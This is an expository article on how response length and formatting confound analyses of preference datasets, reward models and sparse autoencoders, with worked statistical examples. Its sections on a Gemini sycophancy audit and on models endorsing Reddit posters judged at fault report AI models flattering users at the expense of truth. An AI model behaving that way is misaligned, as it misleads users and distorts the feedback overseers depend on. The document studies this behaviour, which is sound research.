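# Length and style confounds in preference data and sparse autoencoder analysis

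## Preference data, sparse autoencoders and confounding

Chatbot developers train their models partly on preference datasets, which contain many thousands of comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another AI model acting as judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers also study these datasets to learn what people value in an answer. Some of them use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into traits a person can name. Judges in many datasets tend to pick the longer or more heavily formatted answer, which often differs from the other answer in other ways too. It may explain more, or come from a better model. Developers and researchers can therefore easily credit a choice to the wrong trait, a problem statisticians call confounding.

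*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks for five countries starting with S. The preferred answer opens with "Sure, here are five countries that start with the letter 'S'" and continues with a numbered list: Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Syria, Serbia. The other answer is shorter and gives Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal on a single line.

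A single pair of answers cannot show why the judge preferred the longer one. Both answers name exactly five countries, so extra information is an unlikely reason here, though it is a plausible one for long answers in general. The list may have been easier to read. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who chose one plan for a bike tour because its list format made the route easier to follow. Length alone may also have influenced the judge. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. The judge may also have liked the cheerful opener or disliked the mention of Singapore. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists verbosity and format among the reasons annotators disagree, so a different judge might have chosen the other answer.

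### Style markers and conversational filler

Style markers are surface traits that a program can count, such as headings, bold text, lists and emojis. Zhang and colleagues also count exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone (the "Sure" that opens the list of countries). A marker can change while the words stay the same. In another of their examples, the prompt asks for the category of a news headline about a Banksy exhibition, and both answers are "Arts & Culture", but the preferred answer is in bold.

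Conversational filler is harder to count because no fixed symbol marks it. It consists of openers, acknowledgements, transitions and closing offers that carry little content. *DSPA* (2026), a paper on steering language models, provides a useful list of examples in short descriptions that one language model wrote of features found inside another. The features described include polite opening phrases that frame what follows, brief acknowledgements, and discourse markers that signal a shift in thought. But a transition can still help a reader follow a difficult explanation, and an acknowledgement can show that the question was understood.

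It is surprisingly hard to make a text longer without adding information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with a short sentence on the benefits of exercise and an inflated version of it. The inflated version is worse prose, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, none of which appear in the original. A judge could cite those facts as a reason to prefer it.

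### From choices to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the judge preferred (the chosen one) and which it did not (the rejected one). Annotators often give a finer judgement. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers then usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The chosen response is only the one judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

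Not every dataset needs an annotator with a form. Some developers ask a language model to judge. Others rate several responses separately and pair the top-rated one with a lower-rated one, or take Reddit comments and let upvotes stand for preference. Movva and colleagues write the general process as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p).$$

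Someone writes a prompt $p$, one or more models produce the responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a judge supplies the label $y$. Length can become a confound before the judge does anything. If one of two models is more accurate and also writes longer responses, the longer responses will win more often even if every judge is indifferent to length.

The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model is usually a language model with one small added layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this becomes

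$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

with $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. A pair that the model scores correctly by two points costs 0.13. The same pair scored the wrong way round costs 2.13.

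This loss has no term for why a response was chosen. Suppose the score includes a term $b$ times the response's length. If chosen responses are longer on average, a small positive $b$ lowers the loss, unless the rest of the score already accounts for those choices. This is true whether the judges liked length, information or the model that tended to write more.

The formula also depends only on differences within a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount set by the prompt. So if a cooking answer scores 3 and a legal answer scores 1, that does not show that the cooking answer is better. This matters when plotting scores against length across many prompts.

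In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then serves as the training signal for the policy, the language model that will write the answers. Developers usually begin with a model that they have already trained on good example answers, and keep a frozen copy as a reference. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

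$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Even with the penalty, a reward for length encourages the policy to write longer responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content, so a modest bias in the scores can produce a large bias in the output.

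Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form: it is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

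The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the steps are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the policy trains directly on the pairs, it is also directly exposed to any tendency for chosen responses to be longer.

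### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher who wants to know what judges reward can write a list of traits and test each one. This works well for traits that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces the list from the data.

Neural networks represent text as vectors, long rows of numbers in which a single position rarely means anything a person could name. An SAE rewrites such a vector as a set of features, of which only a few are active at once. It has two halves. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns the input vector $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them:

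$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. For the winning list of countries, an SAE might report a numbered-list feature at 2.1, a European-geography feature at 0.8 and nearly everything else at zero. (The numbers are invented.)

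Accurate rebuilding is not enough, because a network with plenty of features could rebuild the input perfectly with most of them switched on, and the result would be as unreadable as the original. Something has to force sparsity. The older method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activations' sizes multiplied by a chosen weight $\alpha$. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives this as its reason for using the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, sets all others to zero and drops the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the largest $n \times k$ activations across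 a batch of $n$ inputs, so that a complicated text can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold determines which activations are kept.

Studies of preference data differ in which vectors they feed to the SAE. Movva and colleagues use text embeddings, which represent a whole response as one vector, in their case of 1,536 numbers. They subtract the embedding of one response in a pair from that of the other and train the SAE on the differences. They also remove the ReLU so that an activation can be positive, when response A shows more of the trait, or negative, when response B does. Their SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair, because they reason that two answers to one prompt differ in a limited number of ways.

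Ferrao and colleagues instead use the activations inside a language model as it processes text, which give one vector per token. SAEs of this type often need tens of thousands of features because they have to cover everything the model represents. These SAEs describe what a particular model computes, whereas an SAE trained on embeddings describes how texts differ. Researchers can also add a feature's direction to the model's activations and observe how the output changes.

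The way response length affects an SAE analysis depends on the SAE's input. An embedding SAE gives one activation per feature for each pair, however long the responses are, though the embedding may carry information about length, and some features do respond to it. A token-level SAE gives 300 activations per feature for a 300-token response, so comparing responses requires token aggregation, a rule for combining those activations into one number. The sum grows with length because it has more terms. The maximum also tends to grow, since a longer text has more chances to contain a high value. The mean avoids this growth but dilutes a trait that appears only once, and the value at the last token depends on what the model has carried forward from earlier tokens.

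Sparse autoencoder features come without labels, so researchers have to interpret them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to look at the inputs that activate a feature most. Researchers now mostly have a language model do this. Movva and colleagues show a model five response pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values and ask which concept best separates the two responses. They repeat this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. A second model then reads 300 new pairs and marks, for each candidate, which response fits the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's activations. They keep the description with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

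This check is sensible, but high fidelity shows only that a description goes along with the feature, not that the feature is about that and nothing else. Suppose a feature really tracks length, and longer responses in the dataset usually contain more examples. The describing model may write "gives concrete examples", and that description will still pass the check.

### Confounder or mediator

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a correction for an automatic chatbot benchmark, calls length a confounder in some places and an "undesirable mediator" in others. Many researchers use the two terms this loosely, but the difference determines what happens when an analyst removes the influence of length.

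Length is a confounder when it affects both whether an answer has a feature and whether judges choose that answer. For example, long answers about travel mention more of everything, including food. If judges like long answers, the feature "mentions food" will appear to make an answer more likely to be chosen, even when it has no effect on their choice. Comparing answers of equal length correctly removes this false effect.

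Length is a mediator when a feature affects length and length affects the judge's choice. For example, adding a relevant fact makes an answer longer, and the longer answer wins. The fact may also have a direct effect on the choice because the judge values the fact itself. The fact caused the win, partly by making the answer longer, and comparing only answers of equal length leaves out that part of its effect.

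Suppose that including a relevant fact directly raises the log-odds that a response is preferred by 0.2, and that it also adds 20 words, which raise the log-odds by another 0.3. Bradley-Terry scores add on this scale, so the fact's total effect is 0.5, but an analyst who holds length fixed will report 0.2. Now suppose that mentioning food has no effect, but responses that mention it happen to be 20 words longer. The analyst will first estimate an effect of about 0.3, and then zero with length held fixed. Controlling for length lowers the estimate by 0.3 in both cases, which is correct for food but wrong for the fact if the question is how much the fact helps. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst needs to know how the responses were produced, or to run an experiment that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, because the regression output is not enough.

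Even when length is clearly a mediator, an analyst may have good reason to remove its effect. Dubois and colleagues ask what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length. They want to measure the direct effect of a model's quality, and they treat any effect that passes through length as a flaw in the judge. This is reasonable if longer answers win because they look thorough, but much less so if the extra words are the explanation the user needed. An analyst who only wants to predict the next vote should not remove the effect of length, because the judges will not correct for it.

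A fourth box, "information", might cause both length and choice, while length causes nothing. Length would then still predict choices, but padding an answer would not win votes. Holding length fixed can then mislead in a new way. If two answers are each 100 words long and one has 40 words of filler, that one has only 60 words of substance and will tend to lose. The regression will make it look as if judges dislike filler, when they may be indifferent to it and only want the substance it displaced.

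Style markers raise the same problem. If a numbered list helps someone follow a bike route, holding formatting fixed removes a real benefit. Lambert goes further and argues that style cannot be cleanly separated from the information itself. That is probably right for the bike route, but it seems too strong for the Banksy headline, where bold type added nothing to a three-word answer.

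## Correlations in preference datasets

An analyst who suspects that judges reward length can first check how strongly length correlates with choice in the dataset. Several simple measures can be used, and they can give different results on the same data. They differ in whether they count words or pairs, and in whether they compare responses to a single prompt or mix prompts together.

### Mean length and longer-response accuracy

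The plainest measure is the average length difference between the chosen and the rejected response. Over $N$ pairs it is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_{c,i}-\ell_{r,i}\right),$$

where $\ell_{c,i}$ and $\ell_{r,i}$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in pair $i$.

HH-RLHF is a dataset of about 169,000 pairs that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that the dataset's chosen texts average about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of 16 characters, or just under three words.

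The 1.7% gap probably understates how much the replies differ in length, because the 956 characters it is measured against cover a whole conversation. In the sample HH-RLHF rows that Oprea and Bâra print, the two texts in a pair differ only in the assistant's last reply. The shared text adds to the 956 characters but doesn't change the 16-character difference. If the last replies averaged 250 characters (an invented figure), the gap would be more than 6%.

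A few extreme pairs can also distort the mean length difference. Suppose the chosen response is longer by 5, 10, 20 and 30 words in four pairs and shorter by 400 words in a fifth. The mean difference is −67 words, which suggests that judges prefer shorter responses, even though they chose the longer response in four of the five pairs.

Longer-response accuracy is the share of preference pairs whose label can be predicted by always picking the longer response, and 50% means no skew. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports it for three datasets that were popular at the time. It was 55.7% for WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions, 59.6% for technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and 63.1% for RLCD, which contains synthetic dialogues. These datasets are old now, but the figures still give a sense of scale.

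A rank test is a compromise between counting words and counting pairs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the pairs by the size of the length difference, ignoring its direction, with the smallest difference ranked 1, and adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the longer response won. In the five-pair example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 out of a possible 15, compared with an average of 7.5 by chance. The 400-word difference still has the most weight, but only as a rank of 5.

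The test also gives a p-value, but it is not very informative for large datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs, so chance alone moves the longer-response accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. At that size, an accuracy of 51% would easily pass a significance test, even though the skew would hardly matter.

*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, used a reward model to choose among five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of prompts. The paper reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. Still, the longest candidate was chosen about one and a half times as often as the 20% expected if the choice had no link to length.

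### Odds ratios for style markers

A response either has a numbered list or it does not, so average differences are a clumsy way to study lists. Analysts can use an odds ratio instead. For preference pairs the natural version looks only at pairs in which exactly one response has the marker:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\text{pairs in which only the chosen response has it}}{\text{pairs in which only the rejected response has it}}.$$

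An odds ratio of 1 means no skew. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. Both responses contain a list in 40 pairs, and neither does in 30. In the other 30, only one response has a list, and that response is preferred in 20 pairs and rejected in 10. The odds ratio is 20/10 = 2.

Ignoring the pairing gives a smaller odds ratio. Lists appear in 60 of the 100 chosen responses and 50 of the 100 rejected ones, so the odds ratio is (60/40)/(50/50) = 1.5. The 40 pairs with lists in both responses provide no evidence about whether judges like lists, but including them pulls the odds ratio toward 1.

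*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that convert easily into odds. A language model read labelled pairs and proposed rules that might explain the choices, such as selecting the response with a numbered list. GPT-4o-mini then applied each rule to every pair, and either voted for a response or marked the rule as not relevant. A rule's accuracy is the share of relevant pairs in which its vote matches the original label.

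The numbered-list rule is 62.3% accurate on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, which means odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the list. Its accuracy is 71.6% (2.5 to 1) in PRISM, a collection of conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, and 73.4% (2.8 to 1) in AlpacaEval's human labels. However, the rule applies to only about 80 AlpacaEval pairs, so the true odds there could easily be below 2 to 1 or above 4 to 1.

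Findeis and colleagues also tested a rule that selects the response which "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matches 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, and it is relevant to about 97% of the pairs in both. People in these two datasets therefore tended to choose the response with this fault. In AlpacaEval the rule matches 52.2% of the labels, which is within sampling error of chance. A rule that selects the "overly general and vague" response matches only about 26% of the relevant labels in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so people usually rejected the response that GPT-4o-mini considered vague.

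### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A reward model gives each response a score, so its link to length can be expressed as an ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2\,\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$, $s_i$ is its score, and the bars denote averages. The result depends heavily on which responses go into the sum.

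Consider two prompts with three responses each:

| Prompt | Lengths | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 300 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 500, 600, 700 | 7, 6, 5 |

Across all six responses, the average length is 400 words and the average reward is 4. The numerator of the correlation is 2,000 and the denominator is 2,800, so the pooled correlation is $r = +0.71$. Within each prompt, however, the reward falls by one point for every extra 100 words. The correlation is −1 for both prompt A and prompt B, so the within-prompt correlation, which is their average, is also −1. The pooled correlation alone would make the reward model appear to strongly favor longer responses.

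The pooled correlation is positive only because prompt B has both longer responses and higher scores. But Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. Subtracting 4 from each reward for prompt B gives both prompts rewards of 3, 2 and 1. This doesn't change the model's preferences or the within-prompt correlation, which is still −1, but the pooled correlation becomes −0.38.

Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, is still +0.54 for the original six responses. Using ranks protects against extreme values and curved relationships, but it does not correct for mixing prompts.

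Singhal and colleagues measure the within-prompt correlation by drawing eight responses to the same input, correlating length with reward inside each set and averaging the results. With only two responses per prompt, each correlation between length and choice is either +1 (the longer one won) or −1 (the shorter one won). The average is then

$$\bar r = 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1,$$

where the accuracy is the longer-response accuracy. So WebGPT's 55.7% is a within-prompt correlation of 0.11 between length and human choice. A reward model that they trained on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 between length and score. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because a vote is much noisier than a score, but they show that a small skew in the labels does not guarantee a small one in the reward model.

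Pooling can also hide a preference that is perfectly consistent. If an analyst treats every chosen and rejected response as a separate row and correlates length with being chosen, the result is

$$r = \frac{\bar d}{2s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of length over all the responses. Let the chosen response be exactly 20 words longer in every pair, and let lengths vary across the dataset with a standard deviation of 200 words. The pooled correlation is 0.05, although the longer response won every time.

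In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra find correlations of 0.017 between choice and positive sentiment and −0.007 between choice and politeness markers, and conclude that neither has much influence alone. They may be right, but these correlations appear to come from pooled rows, which would push them toward zero. If the texts included the shared conversation, that would push them closer still.

### The Gemini sycophancy audit

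Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gives a real example of an overall correlation that conceals larger ones. The study audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. It uses 350 prompts in seven categories, and AI judges score the responses from 1 to 5. The outcome is a sycophancy score rather than a choice between two responses, but the statistical problem is the same.

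In a sample of 1,200 responses, Spearman's correlation between length and judged sycophancy is +0.178. It is +0.548 for "Authority Pressure" prompts, in which a user claims expertise to push a false statement, and +0.510 for requests for help with unethical plans. Four of the other five categories also have positive correlations. The exception is "Egotistical Validation", in which users demand praise for their intellect or abilities. The correlation there is −0.163 because the most sycophantic responses are short and effusive.

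The overall figure can be lower than most of the category figures because it also reflects differences between categories. A category with short responses and high scores pulls it down, even if longer responses score higher within every category. Egotistical Validation is plausibly such a category. Without extra safety instructions, the models' sycophancy scores averaged 3.27 there, against 1.72 for the unethical plans.

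Keough offers two explanations for the positive correlations. Judges may give long responses higher sycophancy scores because they are long, or long responses may contain more flattery, since praise adds words. Keough takes the one category with a negative correlation as evidence against a pure length effect, because a judge who responded only to length would produce a positive correlation in every category. This is correct, but length could still partly sway judges if the shorter responses in that category were much more sycophantic.

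Some other evidence suggests that flattery can be brief. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. The paper also describes a length correction that cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, although correlations within prompts remained.

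Keough's category figures still mix different prompts, so they are not within-prompt correlations. Repeated prompts also make the results less certain than the number of responses suggests. If $m$ responses share each prompt and scores for the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample is smaller than the actual one by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The full audit has 8,830 responses, about 25 per prompt, with a within-prompt correlation of $\rho = 0.171$. This correlation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 5.15, to about 1,716 independent responses. The length check uses fewer responses per prompt, so its effective sample size should shrink by a smaller factor.

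### Partial correlation

Sometimes the question is about another feature, with length as the nuisance. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables go together after removing whatever a straight-line fit on a third variable can predict in each of them. For a feature $f$, choice $c$ and length $\ell$ the formula is

$$r_{fc\cdot \ell}=\frac{r_{fc}-r_{f\ell}\,r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{f\ell}^2)(1-r_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

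Suppose a feature such as "gives examples" correlates 0.20 with choice and 0.50 with length, and length correlates 0.30 with choice. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 between the feature and choice. Subtracting this from 0.20 leaves 0.05, and dividing by $\sqrt{(1-0.50^2)(1-0.30^2)}=\sqrt{0.75\times0.91}=0.83$ gives a partial correlation of 0.06, controlling for length.

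So most of the original 0.20 correlation disappears. But the result is sensitive to the inputs. If the feature correlated 0.70 with length instead of 0.50, the partial correlation would be −0.01, and the analyst might report that judges slightly dislike examples.

The three input correlations should come from differences within pairs, because a partial correlation of pooled data has all the problems of pooling. The adjustment also assumes a linear relationship between length and preference. If judges like responses of around 300 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones, a straight line would miss most of that pattern, and any feature common in 300-word responses would appear valuable in itself. If examples made the responses longer, length is a mediator and 0.06 understates the total effect of examples. Regression extends the same adjustment to many style markers at once.

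### Why datasets disagree

Not every dataset has a length skew. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected choices from people and from GPT-3.5 and found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. Both averaged 49.5 words in the human data, while GPT-3.5's preferred responses were slightly shorter than those it rejected.

| Dataset | Who or what chose | Length result | Source |
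|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | Longer response wins 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | Longer response wins 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD | Automatic labels | Longer response wins 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | Length rule matches 57.1% | Findeis and colleagues |
| PRISM | Study participants | Length rule matches 57.7% | Findeis and colleagues |
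| AlpacaEval | Human annotators | Length rule matches 52.2% | Findeis and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | People | Chosen longer by 16 characters | Oprea and Bâra |
| Alpaca-7B responses | People | 49.5 words for both | Bansal and colleagues |
| Alpaca-7B responses | GPT-3.5 | Chosen 49.0 words, rejected 50.2 | Bansal and colleagues |
| PIKA | Reward model | Chosen longer by 7.5% | *PIKA* |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the developers produced the responses. Bansal and colleagues generated all of theirs with one small model, Alpaca-7B, and limited each response to 128 tokens. One model tends to write in one style, and the limit rules out very long responses, so judges saw little variation in length. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that people may still prefer longer responses in general.

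RLCD has the largest skew in the table, but no judge compared its responses. Its developers used different prompts to generate the good and bad responses, for example by asking a model for unhelpful outputs, and labeled each response according to its prompt. The 63.1% therefore reflects how a model writes when asked to be unhelpful rather than anyone's preferences.

A milder version of this happens whenever a dataset compares responses from strong and weak models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, short responses are more common among the rejected than among the chosen. But many of the chosen responses come from proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models, so the paper is right not to treat the length gap as proof of a bias toward verbosity.

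*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, also compares AI judges' choices with people's. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose a long answer over the concise one that people preferred. Gemini 2.5 did so in 248 of its 432 disagreements. These numbers suggest that the AI judges favor length more than people do, but they need to be compared with how often people chose the shorter answer across all pairs. If people did so in 59% of pairs, a judge that made mistakes at random would also produce a figure of 59%.

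*DeepRepoQA* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions about code, subtracts the human score for each answer from the AI score and correlates the gap with answer length. The subtraction cancels out any quality that both kinds of judge recognise equally. The correlation is 0.179, so AI scores tended to rise relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length explains only about 3% of the variation in the gap.

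Preferences for length and detail also seem to vary between groups of people. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. The rules that fitted one group's choices favoured concise responses, while the rules for the other often favoured more detail. The evidence is thin because it rests on 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and the researchers selected the pairs by whether the group liked or disliked a particular model.

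The skew toward longer responses seems to persist among experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians between responses to medical questions, and found that the preferred responses were systematically longer.

The usefulness of a long answer also depends on the prompt, since a request for a treatment plan leaves more room for detail than a request for a headline's category. In the pooled medical data, clinicians gave failing accuracy ratings to 24% of the shorter responses and 50% of the longer ones. Accuracy failures were also more common on long case descriptions (39%) than on short ones (24%). Hard cases may draw longer responses, so the pooled difference doesn't establish that writing more makes a model less accurate.

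### What a correlation cannot show

None of these measures can show whether judges chose a response because it was long. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study that compares ways of assessing quality, illustrates the problem most clearly. It paired better outputs with worse ones, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. People preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, so the longer-response accuracy must lie between 66.2% and 67.6%. These results are equally consistent with judges who care only about quality and judges who care only about length. Partial correlation cannot separate the two explanations because the better output is almost always the longer one.

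The medical data have the same problem in a less extreme form. Elhassan and colleagues predicted 5,168 of the clinicians' choices from different sets of features and reported a pseudo-$R^2$ for each set, where 0 means the features do no better than a coin toss and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty. The pseudo-$R^2$ is 0.551 for ratings of accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness together, which they describe as surface features that explain slightly more than safety does.

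All the features together reach only 0.731, though, so the two sets must overlap a great deal. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the figure by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The rest could be attributed to either set. It is also doubtful that completeness is a surface feature, since it is a clinician's view of whether the response covered what it should. The paper gives no separate figure for length, so the 0.588 cannot be treated as a measure of length bias.

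Findeis and colleagues similarly caution that several sets of rules may fit the same labels equally well, and that a good fit does not prove that any annotator had the rule in mind. They argue that an undesirable rule with a good fit is still a cause for concern. This seems right for anyone who plans to train a reward model on the data.

A correlation of zero is also inconclusive. The equal averages that Bansal and colleagues found could mean that length made no difference, that people preferred longer responses to some instructions and shorter responses to others, or that they liked length but the longer responses contained more mistakes. Averages can also hide variation in the same study's ratings. People's ratings had no clear relationship with length, but responses that GPT-3.5 rated 2 out of 7 averaged 32 words, while those it rated 7 averaged 47.

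## What people say they want and what they reward

People who choose longer answers may be making a mistake, or they may want longer answers. One way to find out is to compare what people say they want from a chatbot (their stated preferences) with the answers they choose (their revealed preferences).

### Length in the PRISM ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want with how they rate answers in the PRISM conversations, which date from late 2023. Participants first rated how important seven attributes of an AI response were to them: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with their own values. They then had up to seven conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis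 covers 29,347 of these first answers, written by 21 models in 7,978 conversations with 1,396 people.

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were rough stand-ins for the surveyed attributes, such as the number of caution phrases for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or AI disclaimers. They then fitted this regression:

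$$\text{rating} = a_c + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \beta_k f_k + \text{model} + \text{position} + \text{error}.$$

Each conversation $c$ has its own baseline $a_c$, so the regression compares only answers to the same prompt that the same person saw. The model and position terms account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The weight $\beta_k$ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature $f_k$.

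Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Relevance to the prompt followed at 3.69, then refusals and disclaimers at −2.14, lists and headings at 1.93, and coherence at 1.58. Caution phrases made almost no difference.

The model and screen position alone explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven features meant to match the survey raises this to 22.6%. Adding the five unsurveyed features instead raises it to 23.1%, so they predict ratings at least as well. All twelve features together raise it to 25.6%, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so 5.56 points seems fairly modest.

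In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the weight on length fell to 1.84. Part of the first-turn weight may therefore come from differences between models that per-model averages do not capture, although later turns also differ from first turns in other ways.

The survey answers and the ratings may conflict less than they seem to. Participants also rated their chosen answer on each attribute, and Chen and colleagues found that they tended to rate longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Someone who says that facts matter most and then picks the longer answer may be choosing the one they believe is more factual. The ratings cannot show whether the longer answers really were more factual.

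### Requests for shorter answers

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and some mentioned length unprompted. Chen and colleagues searched for these comments using word-based rules, and detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of participants and at least one request for a shorter answer from 7%.

The more often people asked for shorter answers, the less they rewarded length in their ratings. For each rated conversation, the researchers took the share of the person's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share that included a request for longer ones. When this score was one standard deviation (about 13 percentage points) higher, the weight on length was 0.78 rating points lower. One request for brevity in five other conversations therefore goes with a drop of about 1.2 points. Most people who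 asked for a shorter answer once would still have rewarded length.

The link held when the score used only earlier conversations (−0.68 points per standard deviation), so people were not just describing ratings they had already given. Oddly, requests had no detectable link to ratings in the same conversation. An independent coder agreed with about three quarters of the requests the word rules flagged, and estimated that the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests people made.

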